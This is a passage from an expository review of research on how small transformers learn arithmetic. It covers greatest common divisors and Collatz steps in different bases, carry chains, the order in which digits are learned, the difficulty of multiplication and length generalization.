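The pattern comes from final digits. In base 10, a number is divisible by 5 if it ends in 0 or 5, and by 4 if its last two digits form a multiple of 4. The higher digits don't matter, because 10 is a multiple of 5 and 100 is a multiple of 4. Final digits don't show whether a number is divisible by 3 or 7. The base-10 network identified 13 divisors, which are all the numbers up to 100 that can be made by multiplying 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 by 1, 5 or 25. In base 11, the network identified only 1 and 11.

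The wrong answers follow the same rule. The network gives the largest divisor it can recognise in both numbers. For practically every pair whose greatest common divisor was 15, it answered 5 in base 10, 1 in base 2 and 15 in base 30.

We can even predict the accuracy this way. A prime $p$ divides both of two random numbers with probability $1/p^2$. The probability that no prime divides both is $6/\pi^2$, or about 0.608. The base-10 network can also handle 2 and 5, so we remove those two conditions:

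$$\frac{0.608}{(1 - 1/4)(1 - 1/25)} \approx 0.844$$

This is close to the observed 84.7%. In base 15, the same calculation gives 71.2%, and the network scored 71.7%. (Charton's appendix combines the primes by a different formula, which gives 88.6% for base 10 and fits less well.)

Larger networks did no better. In base 30, a network with 300,000 parameters scored 93.3% and one with 714 million scored 93.4%. Longer training sometimes helped. In base 1000, the network made no visible progress for about 100 epochs, then learned to recognise 3. Its accuracy on pairs with that divisor rose from 0.2% to 93% within five epochs. Better training data helped more. When Charton included many more small numbers and large common divisors, the base-10 network identified 65 of the hundred divisors, and the best networks in large bases identified 91.

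These networks learned small primes roughly in order. With each new prime, they could split every class they already distinguished into multiples of that prime and other numbers, so Charton calls the method a sieve. The textbook method, Euclid's algorithm, is unrelated. It repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder when divided by the smaller, and it gives the right answer in any base.

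Charton also made all the divisors equally common in training. The accuracy of one base-10 network on random pairs then fell from 81% to 6% in a single epoch, although it still identified 14 divisors. For pairs in which it detected no common divisor above 1, it now mostly output 11 or 19 instead of 1. Accuracy can therefore change greatly with little change in the network's ability to tell pairs apart.

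### Long Collatz steps

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, chose a harder function, with millions of possible answers. It comes from the Collatz sequence, which replaces an even number $n$ with $n/2$ and an odd one with $(3n+1)/2$. A "long step" starts at an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd again. From 7, the sequence runs 11, 17, 26, 13, so the long step turns 7 into 13. If the odd rule applies $k$ times and the halving $k'$ times, the result is

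$$\kappa(n) = \frac{(3/2)^k (n+1) - 1}{2^{k'}}$$

For 7, $k = 3$ and $k' = 1$. Charton and Narayanan proved that the last $k + k' + 1$ binary digits of $n$ determine both lengths. The last five binary digits of 7 are 00111, and every number with that ending has the same two lengths.

Researchers trained 56 transformers, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random examples each, with numbers up to a trillion. Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, but only 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. Even bases generally did better than odd ones.

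The accuracies clustered around a few values because the networks learned one binary ending after another, in the same order in every base. Odd numbers with lengths $k$ and $k'$ make up $1/2^{k+k'}$ of all odd numbers, so learning each ending raises accuracy by a fixed amount.

| Newly learned binary endings | Share of odd numbers covered so far | Some bases that stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 25% | 3 |
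| 1011 | 37.5% | 11 |
| 1101, 00111 | 56% | 5, 13, 19 |
| 00101, 10011, 101111 | 72% | 7, 21, 27 |

The base-11 network was right on more than 96% of numbers with the endings it had learned and on less than 1% of the rest.

In most of their failures, the base-27 network and the others carried out the right steps but repeated them the wrong number of times. From 53, for example, the sequence runs 80, 40, 20, 10, 5, using the odd rule once and then halving four times. The base-27 network had learned to halve at most three times after a single use of the odd rule, so on numbers like 53 it stopped one halving too early, which here would give 10 instead of 5. In most odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were exactly the right answer multiplied by 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of 2. Even the best networks had a similar limit. The base-32 network failed on every number that needs the odd rule more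 than nine times, but such numbers are so rare that its accuracy was still 99.7%.

The base matters because a number's last binary digits are easier to read from its numeral in some bases than in others. In base 32, the final digit alone determines the last five binary digits, and in base 24 it determines the last three. In an odd base, even the last binary digit depends on the whole numeral, because every power of an odd number is odd, so a number is even only if its digits have an even sum.

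To test whether the networks might have converted each number to binary first, Charton and Narayanan trained 108 networks only to convert numbers from one base to another. Only eight reached 98% accuracy. Six of those converted from base 4 to base 2, 8 or 32, and two from base 12 to base 24. Nearly all the others stayed below 0.2%, including every network that started from an odd base.

The odd-base networks in the main experiment are therefore unlikely to convert entire numbers to binary, even though they sort them by their binary endings. Sorting takes only the last few binary digits. The base-5 network distinguished endings of at most five digits, whereas a number near a trillion has 40. The test doesn't rule out some way of finding the last few digits without the rest, and Charton and Narayanan say that how the networks do it remains a mystery. In another experiment, they trained networks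 to output only $k$ and $k'$, which looks like an easier task, but the odd-base networks learned only to answer 1 and 1 every time.

### How far a carry can travel

*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) simplified the task to a single Collatz step, $n/2$ for even $n$ and $3n+1$ for odd $n$, and measured how many different training examples a transformer needs in each base. The main comparison used only even bases, where each digit of $n/2$ depends on just two neighbouring digits of $n$, so any large difference between the bases should come from $3n+1$.

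To compute $3n+1$ by hand, we start at the units with a carry of 1. A digit $d$ that receives a carry $c$ becomes $(3d + c) \bmod b$, and the carry to the next digit is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{3d + c}{b} \right\rfloor$$

The carry can be 0, 1 or 2. Here are two odd numbers and their results in two bases:

| | Base 6 | Base 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 173 | 445 | 255 |
| 3 × 173 + 1 = 520 | 2224 | 1010 |
| 169 | 441 | 251 |
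| 3 × 169 + 1 = 508 | 2204 | 774 |

In both base 6 and base 8, 173 and 169 differ only in their last digit. The results also differ in only one digit in base 6, but in base 8 they differ in every digit and in length.

The reason is that in base 6 each digit sends on the same carry whatever carry it receives. Tripling a 4, for example, and adding a carry of 0, 1 or 2 gives 12, 13 or 14, all of which contain two sixes, so the 4 always sends on 2. In base 8, a 5 gives 15, 16 or 17, so it sends on 1 if it receives nothing and 2 otherwise. The carry from a 2 also depends on the carry it receives, and a run of such digits can pass the effect of the units all the way to the front, as a run of columns that sum to 9 does in decimal addition. Every base divisible by 3 behaves like base 6, because adding at most 2 to a multiple of 3 never reaches the next multiple of 3, and so never reaches the next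 multiple of the base.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez turned this into a number, the carry measure. Let $P_c$ be the probability distribution of the outgoing carry when a random digit receives the carry $c$. The measure is the largest difference between two such distributions:

$$\eta_1(b) = \max_{c \neq c'} \mathrm{TV}(P_c, P_{c'})$$

The total-variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It is 0 if the incoming carry makes no difference and 1 if it changes the outcome completely. For $3n+1$, TV is 0 if the base $b$ is divisible by 3, and $1/b$ in the other bases tested.

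For ordinary addition, the measure equals the share of columns that sum to $b - 1$. This share is $1/b$, so it is above zero in every base.

Before training, Gomezjurado Gonzalez wrote down what two explanations predicted. Bases with shorter numerals should need fewer examples if numeral length matters most, while bases with a measure of zero should need fewer if carries matter most. Three comparisons were to decide between them: 16 against each of the bases 6 and 12, and 8 against 6 alone. All three results matched the prediction based on carries. The table gives the number of different training integers needed for 90% accuracy on unseen numbers up to 200,000, averaged over two runs.

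| Base | Carry measure | Digits in 200,000 | Integers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 7 | 410 |
| 12 | 0 | 5 | 1,700 |
| 24 | 0 | 4 | 2,000 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 5 | 5,500 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 6 | 6,200 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 18 | 7,300 |

The three easy bases are all multiples of 3, so they might be easy for some other reason. Gomezjurado Gonzalez therefore replaced $3n+1$ with $5n+1$, for which the carry measure is zero in multiples of 5. Base 10 then needed about 470 integers and base 20 about 2,000, while base 6 needed about 10,000, so the advantage of base 6 depends on the multiplier.

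The result also held for a transformer without a separate encoder, and for networks with a quarter and four times as many parameters. It held for division by 3 as well, where networks needed about 500 integers or fewer in bases 6 and 12 and about 3,000 in the others. Gomezjurado Gonzalez had expected the base to make little difference there, because long division passes the remainder from the leading digit to the units, the same order in which the network writes its answer. The difficulty therefore can't come only from having to write the leading digit before working out the carries.

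The carry measure doesn't explain all the differences. It is zero in bases 6, 12 and 24, yet base 6 takes far fewer examples to learn than the other two. This may be because larger bases have more digit symbols, so a small training set may not cover all their combinations, but Gomezjurado Gonzalez noticed this only after seeing the results.

With enough examples, networks in every base reached nearly perfect accuracy. With slightly too few examples, the networks in bases 8 and 16 failed more often on odd numbers with longer runs of carry-sensitive digits. Quirke and Barez's one-layer addition network, which used only the two columns to the right of each digit, failed in a similar way.

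### What training adds to the digits

When trained on too few integers, the networks showed the long delay of grokking. To find out what they learn during this delay, Gomezjurado Gonzalez took the encoder, the half that reads the input, from a base-8 network that had trained for a very long time on only 1,000 integers. Gomezjurado Gonzalez kept this encoder fixed and trained a new decoder, the half that writes the answer, from scratch on 1,000 integers. The new decoder reached 96% accuracy, compared with 27% for a new decoder with a fixed random encoder and 37% for a whole network trained from scratch for the same time.

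Given 50,000 integers, the new decoder passed 99% even with the random encoder. So the slow phase produces something in the encoder that can replace tens of thousands of examples. However, all these runs used one learning rate, and the random encoder might have done better with another.

Linear probes gave a misleading picture of what the encoder had learned. A probe could read the remainder of $n$ after division by 16 perfectly from the trained encoder, but also from an untrained one and from the input digits themselves, because the last two digits in base 8 determine this remainder. The leading digit of the answer was a better test, because it can depend on many digits. Probes predicted it with 61% accuracy from the input digits, 85% from the untrained encoder and 99.5% from the trained one.

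The binary endings in the long Collatz task are remainders of the same kind, so finding them with a probe in base 16 or 32 would show very little. Finding them in base 11 would be more informative, because there the ending depends on every digit of the numeral.

### Other ways to carry

We can also keep the base and change the carrying rule. Dawes and colleagues studied rules that differ from the school method but still add correctly. In base 3, for example, one valid rule sometimes carries a 2 and never a 1. Counting from zero then gives

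00, 02, 01, 20, 22, 21, 10, 12, 11

Here 02 means one and 01 means two. Since 2 + 1 = 3, adding them gives 0 in the units and a carry of 2, so the answer is 20, which means three. The rule is the school method with the symbols 1 and 2 swapped.

Other rules carry different amounts for different pairs of digits. There are $b^{b-2}$ valid rules in all for two-digit numbers in base $b$: 3 in base 3, 16 in base 4 and 125 in base 5. Some of these rules fail for longer numbers. Under one base-4 rule, (001 + 002) + 003 gives 322, but 001 + (002 + 003) gives 022. Addition must give the same result however the numbers are grouped, so this rule is valid only for two-digit numbers.

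Dawes and colleagues trained very small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time like the LSTM, on all pairs of three-digit numbers under each rule, then tested them on numbers of up to ten digits. The networks were nearly perfect on six-digit numbers and highly accurate on ten-digit ones when the rule always carried the same amount, as the school method does. They did much worse with most of the other rules.

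To explain the differences, the researchers measured three properties of each rule. The first is the fractal dimension of the boundaries in a table that has a cell for every pair of numbers, coloured by the carry the pair produces. For the school method, the boundary is a straight diagonal line between the pairs that carry and those that don't. Rules that carry several different amounts have boundaries that are jagged at every scale, and so have a higher fractal dimension. The second property is how often the rule carries, and the third is the share of random triples that give the same result however they are grouped.

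| Property of the rule | Rank correlation with the best accuracy on six-digit sums |
|---|---|
| Fractal dimension of the boundary | −0.87 |
| Frequency of carrying | −0.66 |
| Share of triples where grouping makes no difference | 0.89 |

Simple, consistent rules were easier to learn. But 125 of the 144 rules belong to base 5, and the rules fall into three distinct groups on all three measures, so the correlations may mostly reflect differences between groups. A rule that carries a single amount also requires less memory, because the network has to store only whether to carry, not which amount.

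Which rule is easiest also depends on how the network represents the digits. When the researchers gave each digit an unrelated vector, swapping symbols made no real difference, and all the rules with a single carried amount were about equally easy to learn. When neighbouring digits had similar vectors, the networks learned faster under the rules that fitted that order. The school method was one of these rules when the vectors followed the usual counting order.

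Much of the success on ten-digit numbers came from the format. The networks received the two units digits together, then the next two digits, and so on, and they gave each answer digit before reading the next pair. The columns were therefore already aligned and in the right order. The networks only had to add two digits and remember a carry, and a recurrent network applies the same parameters at every step. A transformer that reads 478+356= has to find the columns itself, so this result doesn't show that it could learn the school method from short sums.

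### Is dependence on notation the mark of a shortcut?

A network's performance can depend on notation even if it isn't using a shortcut, because the school method depends on notation too. Anyone who computes $3n+1$ digit by digit has to track longer chains of carries in base 8 than in base 6. In the single-step experiments, the carry measure predicted which bases would be easy before any training, and the differences in accuracy disappeared once the networks had enough examples. We would expect this if the networks were gradually learning an exact method for handling digits, but they could also be learning to handle longer and longer chains without ever learning a general rule.

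The greatest-common-divisor networks are a clearer example of shortcut learning. A base-10 number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is, so the notation didn't make the task impossible. But the base-10 network trained on ordinary random pairs used only the divisors it could read from the final digits, and failed on every pair whose greatest common divisor was 3. With different training data, networks of the same design learned to recognise 3, 7 and 11 in base 10. The first network therefore failed because of what it had learned, not because of the base or the architecture alone.

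The long Collatz networks are harder to classify. Charton and Narayanan write that the networks don't rely on shortcuts, but also that they don't learn an algorithm that works for all inputs. Both statements make sense if we specify which inputs they apply to. The base-11 network has a nearly exact method for numbers that end in 001 or 1011 in binary, but it fails on almost all other odd numbers. Since the networks learned the endings in the same order in every base, that order must come from the task and its training examples, while the base affects how many of the endings a network learns.

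Notation can also matter when the arithmetic stays the same. The spaces that helped the multiplication networks of Satariyan and colleagues changed no digits or carries, so neither final digits nor longer carry chains can explain the gain. The size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers trained only one network without spaces.

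## In what order are digits learned, and why is multiplication harder to learn than addition?

The order in which a network writes the digits of its answer is also part of the notation. If it writes the units first, each digit of a sum depends on only one column and one carry, whereas a leading digit written first may depend on every column. The evidence that writing the units first makes addition easier to learn is mixed. Networks also usually learn to get some other digit right before the units digit, even though the units digit depends on only one column.

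### Writing the units first

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained six-layer transformers with 10.6 million parameters to add two numbers of up to three digits. With answers in the usual order, accuracy levelled off at about 87%, even with 10,000 training examples. With the digits of each answer reversed, so that 128 + 367 = 495 was written with 594 as the answer, accuracy reached 99.97%. It rose abruptly from almost zero to almost 100% somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

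However, the reversed examples also had a dollar sign at each end, which the ordinary ones did not. In earlier trials, padding numbers with zeros to a fixed length had improved both formats, and Lee and colleagues found that a single marker could replace the padding. The dollar signs may therefore account for part of the gap.

When the researchers left half of all three-digit numbers out of the training data, networks with reversed answers still added those numbers almost perfectly, so they had not simply learned a table of sums. They had more trouble when the training data lacked a digit in one column. A network that had never seen a 5 in the units column correctly answered only 66% of sums with a 5 there, although it had seen plenty of 5s in the tens and hundreds. It had learned the columns partly separately, whereas the school method applies one rule to every column.

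### The highest digit usually comes first

*Shattered Compositionality* trained networks of the same design on a million sums of four numbers, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units, whether they wrote the answer forwards or backwards. They learned faster when they wrote it forwards. Lee and colleagues used two numbers per sum and far fewer examples, so both results can be right, but reversing the answer evidently does not always help.

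The same order appeared in networks with 100 million parameters and in Pythia-1B, a language model already trained on ordinary text. It also appeared in sums of two numbers. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) also found that networks adding two numbers, units first, got the leading carry digit right before anything else. The networks adding four numbers had still not learned the units digit after two million training steps when they used either of two other ways of encoding position, one of them rotary.

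The network's wrong answers missed by up to several hundred early in training, and later by only a few units. The network was in effect estimating the sum with increasing precision, while a person adding on paper knows the exact units digit before knowing roughly how large the answer is.

### Why the units digit is hard to learn

The explanation in *Shattered Compositionality* is that training first picks up whatever single input digits reveal about the answer. The paper measures this with mutual information:

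$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is zero if knowing $X$ leaves the probabilities of $Y$ unchanged. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, is the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ within each group of cases that share a value of $Z$, averaged over the groups.

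Suppose we add two random numbers from 00 to 99, as in 78 + 56 = 134. The answer's hundreds digit is 1 if the tens column produces a carry. This happens 94.5% of the time if the first number's tens digit is 9, but only 4.5% of the time if it is 0. The first number's tens digit alone provides about 0.27 bits of information about the answer's hundreds digit.

When 78 is added to a random number, the 8 alone provides no information about the last digit of the sum. The other number's units digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the sum's is too. The 8 becomes informative once we also know whether the units column produces a carry. If it does, the 8 has been added to at least 2, and the sum ends in a digit from 0 to 7. If it doesn't, the sum ends in 8 or 9. Averaged over all digits, the mutual information between an addend's units digit and the sum's, conditional on the carry,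 is about 0.42 bits.

This suggests why the network learns the higher digits first. To predict the hundreds digit, it needs some information about the carry out of the tens column, and that information makes the tens digit easier to learn. To get the tens digit right, it needs the carry out of the units column, which then makes the units digit easier to learn. The paper proves that sums of four numbers have the same pattern of zero and nonzero information.

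The measure applies to one input digit at a time. Together, the units digits fully determine the last digit of the answer, but they provide no clue that a network could use before it has learned to combine them.

The researchers tested their account by replacing the thousands digit of each training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. The networks then got each of the three lower digits wrong about 90% of the time, no better than guessing. Because the random targets might have disrupted training, the researchers also trained networks on the correct answers but ignored errors on the thousands digit. Accuracy on the lower digits still stayed at chance for 800,000 steps.

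Learning the higher digits clearly helps the network learn the lower ones, but it doesn't always need the next digit up. With reversed answers, randomising the tens digit did not stop the network from learning the units. With answers in the usual order, the network still learned the lower digits when the hundreds digit was randomised, but took about five times as long.

Multiplication by a single digit provides another test of the account, because the input digits give different clues to the answer. Networks trained to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit learned the units digit early and the other digits mainly from the leading digit downwards. In multiplication, unlike in addition, knowing the units digit of one number can narrow down the units digit of the answer. If a number ends in 5, its product ends in 0 or 5, and if it ends in an even digit, the product is even.

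### When partly learned skills interfere

The same paper trained networks to compare two four-digit numbers. A person would compare the thousands first and look at the hundreds only if the thousands are equal. The networks learned to compare all the positions at about the same time, and these skills interfered with one another. On pairs such as 9157 and 1157, which differ only in the thousands, the networks first improved, then got worse as they learned to answer "equal" when digits match, and later recovered.

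In sorting, some of the interference lasted. Given 1000, 6589, 6682 and 9999, a network sometimes swapped the last digits of the middle two numbers and wrote 6582 and 6689. Such mixing errors occurred in 6.6% of cases like this one, where the hundreds and units digits favour opposite orders, and in 3.6% where they favour the same order. The error rate on ordinary test questions was 1.7%. Another network learned a shortcut. Trained on random numbers up to 9999, it sorted new random numbers perfectly but got fewer than 10% of questions right when the four numbers each had a different length, from one to four digits.

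*Shattered Compositionality* argues that this kind of competition makes networks brittle when inputs change. The evidence is good for sorting but weaker for addition. On sums with the largest possible carry in every column, the networks scored 99.99% when adding two numbers and 95% when adding four, even though they had learned the digits in the "wrong" order. A network can therefore learn skills in an unusual order and still develop an accurate method.

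The paper also added clauses to school word problems and found that ten open language models became less accurate with each added clause. The models sometimes left out a number or counted it twice, which resembles the mixing errors. But longer problems offer more chances for any kind of mistake, so these errors may have a different cause.

### The middle digits of a product

When both numbers have several digits, the middle of the product becomes the hardest part. Number the digits from 0 at the units, and let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two numbers. Each column has a running sum $\hat{c}_k$, made up of all the digit products that belong there plus the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the column to its right:

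$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}$$

The answer's digit is the last digit of $\hat{c}_k$, and the remaining digits form the next carry. For 478 × 356 = 170,168, the columns are:

| Place | Digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8×6 | 0 | 48 | 8 |
| Tens | 7×6 + 8×5 | 4 | 86 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 4×6 + 7×5 + 8×3 | 8 | 91 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4×5 + 7×3 | 9 | 50 | 0 |
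| Ten thousands | 4×3 | 5 | 17 | 7 |
| Hundred thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In multiplication, the hundreds digit depends on six digit products, three in its own column and three through the carry. When both numbers have four digits, the thousands digit depends on ten products, and carries can be as large as 35. Distant columns also matter more often than in addition. An incoming carry changes the outgoing carry one time in ten in an ordinary sum, but a carry of 8 into a column of a product changes the outgoing carry about eight times in ten.

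The first and last digits of an answer are easier than the middle ones. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and rounding the numbers often gives the first. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests that language models find the first digit of 592 × 392 this way, from 600 × 400 = 240,000.

### Where ordinary training gets stuck

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a transformer with two layers of four heads to multiply four-digit numbers, with every number written starting from the units digit. Trained only on questions and answers, it got about 81% of individual digits right but fewer than 1% of whole products. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit, but never the four digits in between. A network with 12 layers of eight heads failed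 in the same way.

To see which digits the small network used, the researchers changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. The middle digits of the network's answer did not respond to all the input digits that determine their correct values. The network had settled into a partial solution and remained stuck there despite further training.

The same small network reached 100% with a training method that Deng, Choi and Shieber introduced in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). At first, the training examples include written steps, such as 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360 for 12 × 34. The method gradually removes symbols from the beginning of the steps until only the question and the answer remain, so the network has to compute internally what it used to write down. Deng and colleagues used this method to train GPT-2 Small, an old language model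 with 117 million parameters, to get 99% of nine-digit by nine-digit products right, compared with none under ordinary training.

### How the successful network multiplies

Bai and colleagues found that in the first layer of the successful two-layer network, a head at a given position attends to two digits, one from each number, and stores information about the pair at that position. When the network writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold information about the relevant pairs.

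For the hundreds digit, for example, the network needs the pairs $(a_2, b_0)$, $(a_1, b_1)$ and $(a_0, b_2)$, as well as the lower pairs that produce the carry. It stores the first pair at the position of $b_0$ and the other two at the position of $b_2$, and the second layer attends to both positions. It stores each pair as a weighted sum of the two digits' vectors. This sum identifies the pair, but later parts of the network still have to multiply the digits.

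A linear probe could read the running sum much more accurately from this network than from the one that got stuck. The account is plausible, but it rests on attention patterns, probes and changes to the input. Replacing the stored pairs with pairs from another question would test it more directly.

The researchers then tried to repair ordinary training without any written steps. They attached a small linear formula to two heads in the second layer and penalised the network when the formula failed to predict the running sum:

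$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{running sum}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra penalty. Accuracy rose from under 1% to 99%. The network again learned the outer digits first, but this time it continued inwards until it had learned them all. It stored pairs of digits in much the same way, and had a head that attended to all the relevant digits at once.

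This shows that the model lacked the running sum and that having it helped. The same hint would also help if the difficulty lay in adding many products or handling large carries, so the result doesn't show that the distance between the digits was the obstacle.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long-range dependency in multiplication comes from writing the digits in a line. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid, where long multiplication needs only repeated steps between neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned that step perfectly. But the grid supplied all the digit products in advance, and the network trained on every intermediate state, so it had much more help than a network trained only on questions and answers. Transformers given the same grid also learned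 the single step, but failed when they had to repeat it. Each step of multiplication can therefore be local, but a transformer that answers in one pass still has to combine information from all the digits within a few layers.

### Other ways out

Ordinary training sometimes does better than it did in the experiments of Bai and colleagues. The table shows how often networks got the whole product of two four-digit numbers right without writing any steps. MathGLM is a language model built for arithmetic.

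| Network | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers (Bai and colleagues) | 80,800 examples, answers only | under 1% |
| The same | written steps gradually removed | 100% |
| The same | added loss on the running sum | 99% |
| GPT-2 Small (Deng and colleagues) | 808,000 examples, answers only | 29% |
| MathGLM, 2 billion parameters (cited by Deng and colleagues) | no written steps | 95% |
| 6 layers (Satariyan and colleagues) | 1 million examples, answers only | 1% |
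| The same | spaces between digits | 89% |

These networks differ in size, data and format, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) reports 99.9% accuracy on five-digit numbers after combining a deeper network, reversed answers and a different mix of training examples. The question in the title of Bai and colleagues' paper is therefore too broad. Their result applies to a particular training set-up, though an obvious one to try.

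The networks that Satariyan and colleagues trained with spaces also learned the product's digits from the outside in, ending with the two middle ones. Networks trained without spaces never improved on the middle digits. In the successful networks, the space before a digit held the incoming carry as an angle on a circle. Patching that space shifted the thousands digit by the predicted amount in at least 95% of cases. Because the researchers matched the questions on the rest of the column, this test doesn't show whether the space held only the carry or the whole running sum.

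Nearly all the remaining errors were off by one, as expected if a carry or an angle were slightly wrong. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found a similar pattern in the higher digits of products from small Qwen language models. In the lower digits, the models' errors mostly preserved parity, so an even digit usually became another even digit. That suggests the models track a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value.

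### Do networks only match fragments?

Before these results, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) had argued in *Faith and Fate* that transformers solve such problems by matching fragments of calculations they saw in training. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. The model did well on new questions of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training included written steps. When models wrote out their steps, the partial calculations in questions they answered correctly had appeared in the training data more often than those in questions they got wrong.

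Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors accumulate. If each of $n$ independent steps goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, all of them are right with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At an error rate of 1%, a 100-step calculation succeeds only 37% of the time. But at 0.01% it succeeds 99% of the time, so accumulated errors are a practical limit only if training can't make each step reliable enough.

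The later experiments weaken the claim about fragments. There are about $8 \times 10^{17}$ products of two nine-digit numbers, and GPT-2 Small learned to compute them from roughly 800,000 examples. Those examples certainly included every product of two single digits, but they can't have included most of the longer calculations. So with suitable training, a transformer can combine familiar steps in new ways. The correlation with frequency is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a network that applied a general procedure would probably be most reliable on the steps that appeared most often in its training.

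Two of their findings still stand. Networks do fail on larger sizes, though we can't tell from this which method they use at the sizes they trained on. The researchers also predicted that networks would readily learn digits that depend on only a few input digits, such as the first and last digits of a product. Both successful and unsuccessful networks learn these digits first.

### What a transformer can express and what training finds

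Suitable parameters for multiplying four-digit numbers existed in the two-layer network of Bai and colleagues, since the same architecture reached 100% accuracy after a different course of training. Ordinary training did not find them because it adjusts the network gradually, and the middle digits provided too little guidance until the network had already linked many digits together. Adding ten layers enlarged the set of methods the network could express but did not help training find the right one.

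A few layers are also enough to compute the carries in addition exactly and in parallel, but whether a network learns this method depends on its training. *Mind The Gap* (2025) draws the same distinction for algorithms in general. Researchers can translate a program directly into a network's parameters, but training often fails to find an equivalent solution, especially when the algorithm needs many sequential steps.

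A failed training run is therefore weak evidence about what transformers can do. A success that depends on removed steps or a penalty on the running sum proves that an exact method fits into the network, but we can't assume that a language model trained on ordinary text has found the same method.

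## Does a method learned on short numbers work on longer ones?

The school method works for numbers of any length, while a memorised table or an attention head tied to a fixed distance fails at new lengths. Testing a network on numbers longer than any it was trained on can therefore expose many shortcuts at once. Researchers call success on this test length generalization.

The test is better at exposing methods tied to fixed positions than methods that mishandle carries, because long carry chains are rare even in much longer random sums. A program that looked only four columns to the right for each carry would add about 99.6% of random 100-digit pairs correctly and 99.1% of 200-digit pairs. A network that scores 98% at such lengths can usually line up the columns, but it may still be unable to pass a carry through ten of them.

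### Adding the wrong digits

Failure on longer numbers is harder to interpret than success, because a network that has learned all 200 cases of the column rule may still fail to line up the columns.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained networks on sums of up to ten digits and tested them on eleven-digit sums. The networks often picked digits next to the ones they should have added. When the researchers rewrote the sums so that matching digits stood side by side, the errors moved to neighbouring positions in the answer. Errors were about equally common with and without carries, so carrying was not the main obstacle on these random sums.

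*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) also points to alignment. Its networks wrote the units digit first, and those trained only on addition failed on numbers longer than those in their training. Networks that also trained on longer examples of a related task, such as adding each column while ignoring carries, could add longer numbers, often as long as those in the related task. The longer examples showed which digits belong together, although they never showed a complete addition.

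*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) separates several causes of failure in a very small transformer. The training data contained all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. These sums include all 200 cases of the column rule. The network got 92% of the sums right. When each number had one more leading zero, as in 049+007=0056, it got fewer than one in a thousand right, although the values and carries were unchanged.

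Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the wider one to 44%, but the network still failed on genuine three-digit sums. Two numbers below 100 never add up to more than 198, so the hundreds digit of every training answer was 0 or 1. The network had apparently learned to treat that digit as a sign of a carry, a rule that, like Kripke's quus, fits all the training examples. Adding examples chosen to contradict this rule reversed the network's preference for the wrong digit, while adding the same number of ordinary examples did not. Even so, accuracy on three-digit sums rose only to 2–5%. It reached roughly 80–86% with a second layer and further rounds of targeted examples.

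Shintani argues that missing column rules can't explain the failures, because every rule appears in the training data. But the first network got 8% of its training sums wrong, so it had not learned all the rules it had seen. Unlearned rules can't explain a collapse as large as the one on the wider layout, but they may explain some of the later errors.

### Four ways to label the digits

If alignment is the obstacle, labels that show which digits belong together should help. The table shows 478 + 356 = 834 under four schemes. The small numbers are position labels, and each stands for a vector that the network receives along with the token.

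| Scheme | The sum as the network receives it | Label of the tens digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 4₁ 7₂ 8₃ +₄ 3₅ 5₆ 6₇ =₈ 8₉ 3₁₀ 4₁₁ | 2, 6 and 10 |
| Index hints | a4 b7 c8 + a3 b5 c6 = c4 b3 a8 | b |
| Abacus embeddings | 8₁ 7₂ 4₃ +₀ 6₁ 5₂ 3₃ =₀ 4₁ 3₂ 8₃ | 2 |
| Position coupling | 4₆ 7₇ 8₈ +₉ 3₆ 5₇ 6₈ =₉ 4₈ 3₇ 8₆ 0₅ | 7 |

Ordinary position labels count tokens from the start of the text. In 1478+1356=2834, the tens digits have the labels 3, 8 and 13, so both the labels and the distances between them differ from those in three-digit sums. Longer sums also contain labels that never occurred in training. Starting the count at a random number during training can fix this second problem, but networks trained this way still did poorly on longer sums.

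Index hints put the labels into the text. If the letter b marks the tens digits, 7 and 5, the network writes the tens digit of the answer by finding each b in the question and adding the digits that follow. During training, the hints start at a random point in a fixed list, so even short sums expose the network to all of them. But the hints make the text about twice as long, and the network has to write them as well as the digits.

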